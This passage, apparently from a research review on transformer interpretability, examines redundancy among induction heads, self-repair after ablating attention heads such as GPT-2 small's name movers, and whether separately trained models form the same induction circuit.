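The first layer also had parallel heads, including three that attended to the previous token. When Singh and colleagues removed these three one at a time, only one seemed to matter much. But when they left on just one head in each layer, each of the three could raise at least one strong induction head above chance, and the best pair reached 90 percent. The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads were many-to-many, so no induction head had a previous-token head of its own.

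To check that the layers worked in series, they removed all three previous-token heads but gave the second layer the attention patterns from a run with those heads intact. Accuracy stayed at 99.85 percent. When they preserved the second layer's values instead of its attention patterns, accuracy fell to 69.87 percent. The three heads therefore contributed to accuracy almost entirely through their effect on where later heads attended, as K-composition predicts.

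The eight second-layer heads may not be exact duplicates. Singh and colleagues forced each head to attend perfectly, so that any remaining errors came from copying. Head 3 then made only 58 errors in 78,400 sequences. It erred relatively often on two of the five labels, and two other heads almost never failed on those labels, which suggests some division of labor. However, the sequences that Head 3 got wrong in the ordinary keep-one test tended to be harder for the other heads too, which is evidence against a division of labor.

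The model didn't need eight heads to solve the task. When Singh and colleagues trained it with a single second-layer head, it took somewhat longer but still learned the task almost perfectly, whichever head they chose. The extra heads may exist because they speed up learning.

### The top few percent in two larger models

Singh and colleagues' model was small enough to train on a laptop in seven minutes. Crosbie and Shutova tested much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They first removed the 1 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (about 10 in Llama and 23 of the 2,304 in InternLM2), then the top 3 percent (about 31 and 69). For comparison, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

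Their tasks test more than plain induction. In one, the model saw ten labeled strings of letters and had to label another. Strings such as "X H X H" had the label "Foo", and random strings had the label "Bar". In another, the model saw 20 examples and had to sort pairs of words into four classes, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy on the first task and 25 percent on the second.

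| Accuracy (%) | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Crosbie and Shutova also tried keeping the heads but blocking their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. In Llama, this caused most of the performance loss that removing the heads did. In InternLM2, it often caused more, possibly because a blocked head still copies something, but the wrong thing. With the top 3 percent of heads blocked, InternLM2's accuracy on repeated letters fell to 61.2 percent, compared with 72.5 percent when those heads were removed.

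Choosing heads by prefix matching mostly avoids mixing up stages, because previous-token heads don't attend to the right place and so score low. Most of the removed heads therefore probably work in parallel, but they don't seem interchangeable. In InternLM2, removing the first 23 heads lowered performance on repeated letters by 14.7 points, and removing the next 46 lowered it by less than one point more. On word pairs, removing the same 46 heads lowered performance by almost 27 points. If all 69 were copies of each other, it would be hard to explain why the second batch matters so much more for one task than for the other.

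These experiments can't show how many other mechanisms the models have. Crosbie and Shutova point out that disabling one part of a model cannot, even in principle, rule out that another part performs the same function.

### Thirty heads in GPT-2 small

Wang chose which heads to remove based on how they are connected. He linked two heads of GPT-2 small if the coupling from the earlier to the later one was exceptionally strong for heads that many layers apart, then grouped the heads with a standard clustering algorithm. One group of 30 contained the five heads with the highest induction scores and the previous-token head L4H11.

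He then froze sets of heads at their average output.

| Frozen heads | Number | Induction gain lost | Matched random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| L4H11 and those 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| The whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Wang concludes that the 25 heads outside the top five carry "redundant machinery" for induction that a search for individual heads would miss. Many of them could instead be earlier stages of the same circuit, which supply the five induction heads with necessary inputs.

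His own numbers fit earlier stages better. The five induction heads are still running in the 72.9 percent row, so the model should have coped well if the other 25 were spare copies of them. The rough test from the toy example also points to stages. Freezing the five heads causes a 60.8 percent drop and freezing the other 25 causes a 72.9 percent drop. These add up to 133.7, far more than the 94.7 percent drop from freezing all 30. If the heads only raised B's logit side by side, the sum should have been smaller than the drop from freezing all 30.

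Wang's grouping method also makes stages likely. Each link runs from a head that writes to a later head that reads, so two copies in the same layer can't be linked directly. They can only end up in the same group through heads they are both connected to.

There is redundancy in the group, but it seems to be mainly among the suppliers. Freezing L4H11 alone reduces performance by 1.9 percent. Freezing the other 24 heads reduces it by 13.5 percent, which isn't clearly above chance, since freezing one of the five matched random sets reduced it by 36.1 percent. Yet freezing all 25 reduces it by 72.9 percent. The simplest explanation is that L4H11 and some of the 24 supply the same information, such as the identity of the previous token, and either source is enough. If so, this is the arrangement Singh and colleagues found in the first layer of their model.

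Some of the 25 may copy as well. With the top five frozen, 39 percent of the gain survives, so something else must still be raising B. The remaining copying is weaker than that percentage suggests. The average loss on the repeat rises to 7.65 nats, so the typical probability of the right token falls from 81 percent to about 0.05 percent, which is still about 24 times the probability from a uniform guess.

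Singh and colleagues' preserved-attention test would help settle the question. An experimenter could freeze the 25 heads and give the five induction heads their attention patterns from an undamaged run. If copying returned, the 25 had mostly been helping the five find B. If it didn't, they had been contributing in some other way, perhaps by copying B themselves.

GPT-2 medium differs from GPT-2 small. Freezing its top five induction heads removes only 4.7 percent of the gain, and the typical probability of the right token stays above 50 percent. Freezing the other 42 heads in the group removes 75.4 percent. Freezing all 47 removes 93.4 percent, which is more than the two separate effects combined, as we would expect if some of the 42 worked in parallel with the five. But five heads are also a smaller share of this model, which has 384 heads, than of GPT-2 small, so the small effect may only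 mean that they do a small share of the copying.

In Pythia-2.8B, the results again suggest that the heads work in stages. Freezing the top five heads caused a drop of 41.3 percent, compared with 96.9 percent for the rest of the group and 97.1 percent for the whole group. But the group has 443 heads, so it could include heads with many different functions. The results for GPT-Neo-125M are inconclusive, because freezing random heads did about as much damage as freezing the group.

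### Copies that respond to different matches

Two of GPT-2 small's five induction heads, L5H1 and L5H5, are in the same layer, so neither can use the other's output. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) asked why a model would have such apparent duplicates. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a layer's output into a small number of recognizable features, and compared the features that each head wrote. They found that L5H1 specializes in matches between long runs of tokens, while L5H5 mainly handles short matches.

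This makes the two heads partly redundant. On a repeated block of random tokens, every match soon becomes a long one, so both heads may attend to the same B. On a text where only one token matches, L5H5 would produce most of the induction behavior. The n-gram account of D'Angelo and colleagues covers both heads with one mechanism, in which each head weights longer matches differently. Different settings of the same mechanism are weak evidence for a second algorithm.

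Similar heads can also specialize in different data and form at different times. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) examined two induction heads in the second layer of one small model. The two heads differed in both ways, with one forming several thousand training steps after the other.

Even two heads that did induction identically might not be copies overall. Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90 percent have several unrelated roles. So we can call two heads redundant only with respect to a particular behavior.

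### A model with its own output for copying

If a model's induction heads partly duplicate each other, a model that had another way to copy might develop fewer of them. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, provide such a case. They add a second output to the transformer, which chooses a position in the text instead of a token from the vocabulary. If $\alpha_t(\tau)$ is the weight that this output gives to position $\tau$ when predicting from position $t$, the probability it gives to token $v$ is

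$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau \le t\,:\,x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau)$$

where $x_\tau$ is the token at position $\tau$. The model mixes this with its ordinary prediction:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(v) + \lambda_t\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

It learns for itself how large $\lambda_t$ should be at each position.

Godey and Artzi trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, with and without the copying output, and tested them on random tokens followed by a repeat of those tokens. On 128-token sequences, including the repeat, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 heads with an induction score above 0.3, and those with the copying output had 4. The models with fewer induction heads copied better. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 nats on the repeat, worse than a uniform guess, while its counterpart with the copying output predicted the repeat almost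 perfectly.

The ordinary models had more induction heads but still failed on long repeats, so their extra heads weren't simply spares. Godey and Artzi attribute the improvement to training. A standard output layer loses over 99 percent of the size of the error signal used to train the rest of the model, whereas the copying output preserves up to 85 percent of it early in a text. When they stopped this signal from reaching the rest of the model, most of the benefit disappeared. Together with Singh and colleagues' finding that extra heads speed up learning, this suggests that the number of induction heads depends on how a model learns to copy as well as on how many heads copying requires.

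The copying output also changes the mechanism, but only at the last step. An ordinary induction head writes B's identity into the residual stream, and the output layer converts it back into a token. The copying output instead assigns the attention weight on B's position directly to the token B. It still finds that position by comparing a query from the current position with a key at each earlier one. To do this by induction, it would still need an earlier component to move information about A forward to B's position.

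The copying output can search a text itself. Godey and Artzi fine-tuned models for question answering that could reach the source documents only through this output, and with five distracting documents the models kept 90 to 97 percent of their accuracy. Godey and Artzi didn't test whether the output also does the searching on the random repeats. There, the remaining induction heads may find B first, and the output may only point to the token they have chosen.

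### Heads that copy by other means

Singh and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of redundancy. In both layers, their keep-one experiments found several heads that could each do part or nearly all of the same job. Wang's results probably show both redundancy among the suppliers in GPT-2 small and two stages of one circuit. The removal experiments in these two studies and in Crosbie and Shutova's do not establish multiple realization, because two parallel heads would produce the same losses whether they took the same steps or different ones. Copy-Paste Language Models are a better candidate for multiple realization, but they differ from ordinary transformers in the component that does the last step, and the comparison is between models rather than within one.

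The best example of induction heads that differ within a single model is still Feucht and colleagues' token heads and concept heads, because different tasks depend on each kind.

Singh and colleagues also found that a model can learn the task using a head that attends only to the wrong label. When they fixed one head to do this, the rest of the model learned to copy both labels it had seen and use the fixed head to subtract the wrong one. They call this an "anti-induction" head, and they sometimes saw one form without intervention when the task had only two labels. An induction score would miss it, since the head attends to the wrong label. This is a different algorithm for the same task, but it depends on having only one wrong answer to subtract. It would be much harder to make it work in ordinary text, where hundreds of earlier tokens could be wrong.

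## What takes over when a copying head is removed?

Ablating an attention head changes the input to all later components, so their outputs can change too. Sometimes these changes compensate for part of the head's lost contribution, an effect called self-repair. In redundancy, by contrast, several heads already contribute to the same behavior in the intact model, and the remaining heads work as before when one is removed.

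The best evidence of self-repair comes from heads that copy names. Like induction heads, they attend to an earlier token and raise its logit, but they select the token by its role in the sentence rather than by what came before it. Much less is known about self-repair after an induction head is removed, and little may occur.

### Measuring repair in logits

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare two quantities. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with every other component held fixed. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when an experimenter ablates the head and lets the rest of the model respond. Self-repair is the difference between the two changes:

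$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to B's logit. An experimenter replaces the head's output with one from an unrelated text, which adds nothing to B's logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so other components made up for 0.3 of the missing 0.5. If B's logit had fallen by 0.7, self-repair would be −0.2, because changes in later components would have lowered the logit by another 0.2.

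By this measure, the four identical heads in the previous section show no self-repair, because removing one lowers B's logit by exactly the 5 it had added. The loss still barely rises, so a small rise in loss is not evidence of self-repair.

The formula works only for heads that directly affect the prediction. A previous-token head acts through an induction head's keys at an earlier position, so it has no direct effect on the prediction of B. An experimenter looking for repair after removing one would have to check whether the induction heads still attend to the right token.

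### What is known about induction heads

Rushing and Nanda remark that models don't seem to self-repair when induction heads or previous-token heads are removed, but they call this anecdotal and give no measurements. They suggest the task may be so basic that models always rely on dedicated heads for it.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) replaced the information that individual heads send to GPT-2 small's induction heads, using sentences with a repeated name. (This is not the Wang who mapped the couplings in GPT-2 small.) Two previous-token heads, L4H11 and L2H2, had an effect through the induction heads' keys. No head had a significant effect through the queries, which is also evidence against pointer arithmetic on these sentences. L2H2 could help explain why GPT-2 small copies so well without L4H11. But this would be redundancy rather than repair,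 because L2H2 runs two layers before L4H11 and its output can't change when L4H11 is ablated.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) tested for repair more directly. They ablated a set of induction heads and measured copying on repeated random tokens. They then froze one other head at a time at its output from the intact model, so that it couldn't respond to the ablation. If copying got worse, the head's response must have been repairing some of the damage. Heads that became more important after the ablation tended to do more of this repair, with a rank correlation of 0.19, about the same as for name-copying heads (0.20). This suggests that some heads respond to the loss of induction heads. But a rank correlation only compares heads with each other, so it doesn't measure how much copying they restored.

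Gong and colleagues also removed the top four induction heads from eight other models, along with ten heads selected by their method. This did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four heads plus ten random ones. But in three of the models, replacing the ten selected heads with the ten next-best induction heads did more damage. These results are weak evidence of repair, because heads that had already contributed to induction before the removal would produce the same pattern.

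### Eight backups for three name movers

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's on average, and it was higher in 99.3 percent of cases. The researchers traced most of this behavior to 26 heads. At the last step, three "name-mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.

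Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check for other heads that did the same job. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages from similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, which surprised them.

They then searched the damaged model for heads that directly raised "Mary" over "John" and called eight of them backup name movers, though they describe the cutoff as arbitrary. Before the ablation, only four of the eight closely resembled the original name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause.

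Gong and colleagues later measured the same shift with zero ablation and their own set of sentences. The table gives each group's direct contribution to the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
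| Whole model | +2.57 | +2.29 | −0.28 |

Self-repair is therefore −0.28 + 2.52 = 2.24 logits, or 89 percent of the name movers' direct effect. The eight backup heads account for only about half of it. Much of the rest probably comes from heads that had been lowering the logit of "Mary" and stopped doing so. Wang and colleagues had found that one of these, L10H7, switched from lowering the correct name's logit to slightly raising it.

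### The Hydra effect and the dropout hypothesis

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

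McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. The total effect of this ablation was usually smaller than its direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also break whatever depends on the layer. In one example, ablating layer 18 made the attention heads of layer 20 contribute much more than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

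Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it could still strengthen it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break a component by accident, which would give an advantage to a model that could cope with the loss. This "natural dropout" would explain why a model uses capacity to compensate for ablations that never happen in ordinary use. But self-repair might also be a side effect of something useful, and its mechanisms give some support to this view.

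### Backup heads and copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains part of how the name movers control later heads in GPT-2 small. A name mover's output enters the queries of later heads, and the paper's analysis of the weights shows that this makes backup heads attend less to the name the name mover has copied. Removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend more to that name and copy it more strongly. Gong and colleagues, for example, measured a rise in the direct contribution of the backup head L10H6 from 0.07 to 0.21 logits.

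The backup heads do not seem to respond simply to how strongly the model already predicts the name. McDougall and colleagues edited the queries of later heads to separate the direction that raises the name's logit from the rest of the name movers' output. This direction made little difference to most backup heads, so some other part of the output must control them. What that part represents is still unclear.

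L10H7 responds in the opposite way. When the model is already predicting a token that appeared earlier in the text, L10H7 attends to that earlier token and lowers its logit. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict another "love", and L10H7 lowers the logit for "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. When the researchers removed everything from the head except copy suppression, it kept 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions for web text.

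In the name task, L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, suppress "Mary" because the name movers predict it. When the name movers are removed, these two heads suppress "Mary" less, so its logit falls less than expected. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair in this task to the two heads. This part of the self-repair comes from weaker suppression rather than from another head taking over the copying.

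Copy suppression could also cause self-repair after an induction head is removed. On repeated random tokens, L10H7 lowers the logit of the correct continuation more than any other head in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues call this anti-induction, although it differs from the anti-induction that Singh and colleagues describe, where a head subtracts a wrong answer. If ablating the induction heads weakened the prediction of the correct continuation, L10H7 should suppress it less. This is a prediction based on how the head works, not a measured result.

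### Rescaling and erasure

Some self-repair requires no change in any head or neuron. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, because the head's output pointed in roughly the same direction as the rest. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head with no other downstream effects, Rushing and Nanda derive

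$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose B's logit is 10 above the average, the head contributes 0.5 logits of that, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so B's logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A scale change of only 2 percent produces 0.19 logits of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on average across many layers, rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. They treat this estimate as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a meaningful average. The kind of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160m, the residual stream shrank on 91 percent of the tested tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. Zero ablation can raise the correct token's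 logit even when the head had been helping to predict that token.

Neurons contribute to self-repair by subtracting less from a token's logit when a head is removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to B's logit, and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neurons no longer subtract 0.7, so B's logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues found that this effect accounted for more of the repair in deeper layers, and for almost all of it by layer 23 of their 32-layer model.

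A few neurons often do much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But the neurons involved vary from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160m, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 percent of the tokens with the most repair. An experimenter therefore can't prevent this kind of repair by ablating a fixed set of neurons.

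### How much repair happens on ordinary text?

The name task uses one narrow type of sentence, and the Hydra experiments ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. They also tested other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. For each head, they looked in particular at the 2 percent of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect.

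Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete, so ablating them still lowered the correct token's logit. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head, from almost none to more than the head's original contribution, in which case the model did better without the head. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the size of the head's direct effect on a token did not predict how much the logit changed after ablation.

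This makes it hard to correct ablation results for self-repair. We can't, for example, assume that an ablation always shows 30 percent of a head's real contribution and scale up every result by the same factor. Rushing and Nanda are more optimistic about using ablations to decide which heads belong in a circuit, because the most important heads usually stand out even if repair reduces their measured effects. Heads of middling importance are more likely to be misclassified.

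### Finding backups by removing the original first

A backup head can be invisible to ordinary ablation. If it contributes nothing while the primary heads are working, removing it changes nothing, just as removing an irrelevant head would. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads. They rank heads by how much their effect grows:

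$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $S$ is the set of primary heads and $u$ is the head under test. $\delta z_u$ is the change in all the logits when $u$ alone is removed, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the further change when $u$ is removed after $S$. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change by its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. A change that adds the same amount to every logit therefore has size zero, which is appropriate because it wouldn't alter any prediction.

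With the three name movers as $S$, this method scored an AUC of 0.94 at finding the eight known backups, compared with 0.60 for ordinary ablation. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. Ablating heads only in the damaged model gave 0.76, because many heads with large effects there also mattered in the intact model.

The recovery also depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues searched for other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage and changed the output by a similar amount. When they used these sets as $S$, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

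The ranking is less precise than its AUC of 0.94 may suggest, since only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight of 141 candidates. The other four may not all be mistakes, because the original list of backups may have missed some heads that take part in the repair. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the method's top eight heads at their intact outputs, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by a further 0.90 logits. Freezing the eight known backups instead reduced it by a further 0.57.

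The drop of 0.57 is also much smaller than the 1.11 logits that the known backups had added to their direct contribution. Other components probably compensated for the freezing. Backups can therefore have backups of their own, so freezing the first set isn't enough to measure everything it contributes.

### Was the second mechanism already at work?

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to distinguish two cases in which ablating a component leaves the output unchanged. The component outputs a signal, $x = u$, and a later component adds $f$, so the final output is $y = x + f$. In erasure, $f = -x$, so the output is zero with or without the first component. In self-repair, $f$ is zero while $x = u$ but becomes $u$ when the first component fails, so the later component supplies the missing signal.

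Most mechanisms of repair are closer to the first case. Rescaling, copy suppression and erasing neurons restore part of a logit without providing a second way to copy, so they can make a head look less important than it was. Rescaling in particular can be a by-product of the intervention. Ablation can put a model into internal states that no real text would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent repair may be only an accidental response to those states.

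Erasure does seem to be part of how many models normally work. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous one wrote. This happened in five of seven model families, on ordinary text and without any ablation. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced it, the opposition weakened. Ablating a component in these models would therefore also remove some of the opposition to it. But the pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the repair in the name task.

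Backup heads are better candidates for a second mechanism, and several findings suggest that they were already active before any head was removed. In the intact model, they contribute 0.57 logits to the correct name and attend to it about six times as strongly as other heads do. Ranking heads by how closely their activity in the intact model correlates with that of the name movers identifies the backups almost as well as the two-step ablation does (0.93 against 0.94). Rushing and Nanda also found cases in ordinary text where the backup heads move names without any intervention.

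The backup heads also seem to compensate when the name movers are weakened but not removed. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of 25 percent, and the backups' importance grew by a similar amount at each step. This is what we would expect if the backups respond to the strength of the name movers' output, which presumably also varies between normal texts.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads might be able to do the same task, with the earliest one doing it and leaving a signal that makes later ones contribute less. This explanation doesn't require the model to have learned to survive damage. As evidence, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to move names. They also found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributes less when its own output is added to its input. The explanation could also account for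 a difference between name movers and induction heads. If several induction heads work in parallel without suppressing each other, removing one would leave the others' outputs unchanged.

Even when backup heads do take over, they may use the same algorithm as the name movers. The four that resemble the name movers find the same name and copy it in the same way, so they differ mainly in location. The other four behave differently in the intact model, but it is unclear whether they still do once the name movers are removed.

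A better test for induction would use the token heads and concept heads of Feucht and colleagues, which probably use different algorithms. Llama-2-7b could still copy English words after they ablated its token heads. They measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether the concept heads contributed more to the correct token's logit after the ablation or the same amount as before. Measuring the concept heads' direct effects before and after the ablation would show whether they were a backup or a second route that was already sufficient.

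## Do separately trained models arrive at the same induction circuit?

A finding about the induction heads of GPT-2 small is more useful if training tends to produce the same circuit in other models. Transformers with more than one layer perform induction, and small ones mostly seem to use the same two-head circuit. But models differ in how many heads implement it, where those heads are, and what else depends on them.

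### Thirty-four models and a bump in the loss

The case that separately trained models learn the same induction circuit began with Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training. Induction heads formed, the model became much better at using earlier text, and its training loss curve had a bump.

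The smeared-key experiment was meant to test whether induction heads cause the improvement in using earlier text or only appear at the same time. Smearing the keys changed when induction heads formed, or whether they formed at all, and the improvement changed with them. Olsson and colleagues also ablated induction heads in small models, which greatly reduced the models' ability to use earlier text.

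"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes its evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for the claim that induction heads do most of the in-context learning in large models. Part of its argument for large models is that many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, so the simplest explanation is that the mechanisms are the same.

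This is good evidence that the same function develops in models of many sizes, but much weaker evidence that the wiring is the same, because a head that used pointer arithmetic would have passed the same behavioral tests. In the experiment with smeared keys, the improvement also occurred in a one-layer model, so it doesn't require the standard wiring.

### Training the same architecture again

Small models trained repeatedly give more direct evidence about wiring. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) uses a synthetic task in which a model must find a match earlier in its input and copy what goes with it. The tests covered GPT-2 and Llama 3 architectures, depths from 2 to 32 layers, and a range of input lengths. One-layer models never solved the task. Every model that solved it developed a previous-token head and an induction head, and its loss dropped sharply at the same time. On harder versions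 of the task, this happened later and more gradually.

The paper's claim that the two heads must be in consecutive layers is too strict, because L4H11 in GPT-2 small writes strongly into induction heads up to three layers later.

Models trained on ordinary text develop the same two kinds of head, but in varying numbers. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* compares four training runs of one two-layer model. In two runs, the model developed one previous-token head and one induction head, and in the other two it developed two of each. The number of induction heads also depends on the training data. In *Patterning* (2026), small models trained on unmodified data usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained on data reweighted most strongly toward induction often had three. On the character-labeling task, Singh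 and colleagues found that their main results about how the two layers connect held across different random starting weights.

In deeper models, individual heads are harder to match between runs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 variants of a GPT-style model, most of them 50 times each with different random starting weights. For each head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other run, then averaged the similarity scores. In one eight-layer model, the average was 1.0 for the first layer but about 0.70 for the fifth. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly. The residual stream was more consistent between runs than the heads that write to it, which helps explain how models with different heads can make similar predictions.

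Bali and colleagues found the least agreement between runs in the middle layers, where induction heads often are. But their study doesn't test induction heads, because their prompts weren't repeated blocks and an induction head has nothing to match in text without repetition. Two heads with the same wiring could also get a low similarity score because one attends more to recent matches and the other to early ones. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two runs use different algorithms.

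The heads that do induction can even change within a single training run. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares the first heads to show strong induction attention with those that show it at the end of training in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models with about a billion parameters each. The overlap, defined as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. In OLMo, all the early heads still qualified at the end, but the final list was about three times as long. In the other two models, some early heads stopped qualifying and others replaced them.

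### Three places for the same circuit

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) explain how random starting weights can determine which heads form the circuit. Their models receive a list of token pairs followed by the first token of one pair, and have to predict that pair's second token.

They begin with two layers and one head per layer. Under their assumptions, 28 numbers can describe everything training does to the matrices that determine where the heads attend and how the output layer reads their results. Each number is the strength of one simple operation, such as attending to the previous position. In practice, training mostly changed four of them:

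- $\alpha$: how strongly the first head attends to the previous token.
- $\beta$: how strongly the second head matches the current token with what the first head wrote at earlier positions.
- $\gamma$: how strongly the output layer reads the token that the second head retrieved.
- $\delta$: how strongly the output layer predicts a memorized partner for the current token, without using the context.

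The first three make up the two-head induction circuit. The 28 numbers also cover the operations needed for pointer arithmetic. Training could have strengthened these operations but mostly didn't, which is further evidence that small models tend to learn K-composition even when positions are available in the residual stream.

With three layers, three pairs of heads could form the circuit. In the table below, $\alpha'$ is how strongly the second head attends to the previous token, and $\gamma'$ is how strongly the output layer reads from the third head. Each pair has its own $\beta$.

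| Circuit | Finds the previous token | Matches and copies | Strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–2 | Head 1 | Head 2 | $\alpha, \beta, \gamma$ |
| Layers 1–3 | Head 1 | Head 3 | $\alpha, \beta', \gamma'$ |
| Layers 2–3 | Head 2 | Head 3 | $\alpha', \beta'', \gamma'$ |

Musat and colleagues varied the starting values of $\beta$ and $\beta''$ and recorded which circuit won. The circuit in layers 2–3 tended to win when $\beta''$, one of its own strengths, started out large. But a larger starting $\beta$ seemed to help the circuit in layers 1–3, which doesn't use $\beta$. The circuit in layers 1–2 seemed to need both values to start out large, although $\beta''$ belongs to a competing circuit.

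Their explanation is that the circuits in layers 1–2 and 1–3 cooperate, because both need head 1 to attend to the previous token. If $\beta$ starts out large, attending to the previous token improves predictions sooner, so training strengthens $\alpha$, which also helps the circuit in layers 1–3. The boundary between these two winners is gradual.

The circuit in layers 2–3 competes with the other two, and the boundaries between it and them are sharp. It conflicts with the circuit in layers 1–2 because head 2 would have to attend to the previous token for the circuit in layers 2–3 and to the token after an earlier match for the one in layers 1–2, and its attention weights must sum to one. This competition may also explain the odd role of $\beta''$. A large $\beta''$ strengthens the circuit in layers 2–3, which hinders the one in layers 1–3 and makes it easier for the one in layers 1–2 to form.

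The conflict between layers 2–3 and layers 1–3 is harder to explain. Both circuits use head 3 for matching and share $\gamma'$. Head 3 could in principle match on the outputs of both head 1 and head 2, as the induction heads in GPT-2 small probably do with the outputs of several earlier heads. Musat and colleagues say that the two circuits use the same layers in different ways, and the training curves from 12 random starts seem to support this. But this is their interpretation of the map of winners, and they do not prove it.

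The 28-number description depends on six assumptions:

- Tokens with memorized partners are interchangeable, so no pair is special.
- Each pair is at a random distance from the others.
- Rare tokens get new vectors in every sequence, so the model can't memorize them.
- The vectors for tokens and positions are at right angles to one another.
- Training adjusts the query and key matrices as a single product.
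- Each head writes to its own part of the stream through a fixed matrix that training doesn't change.

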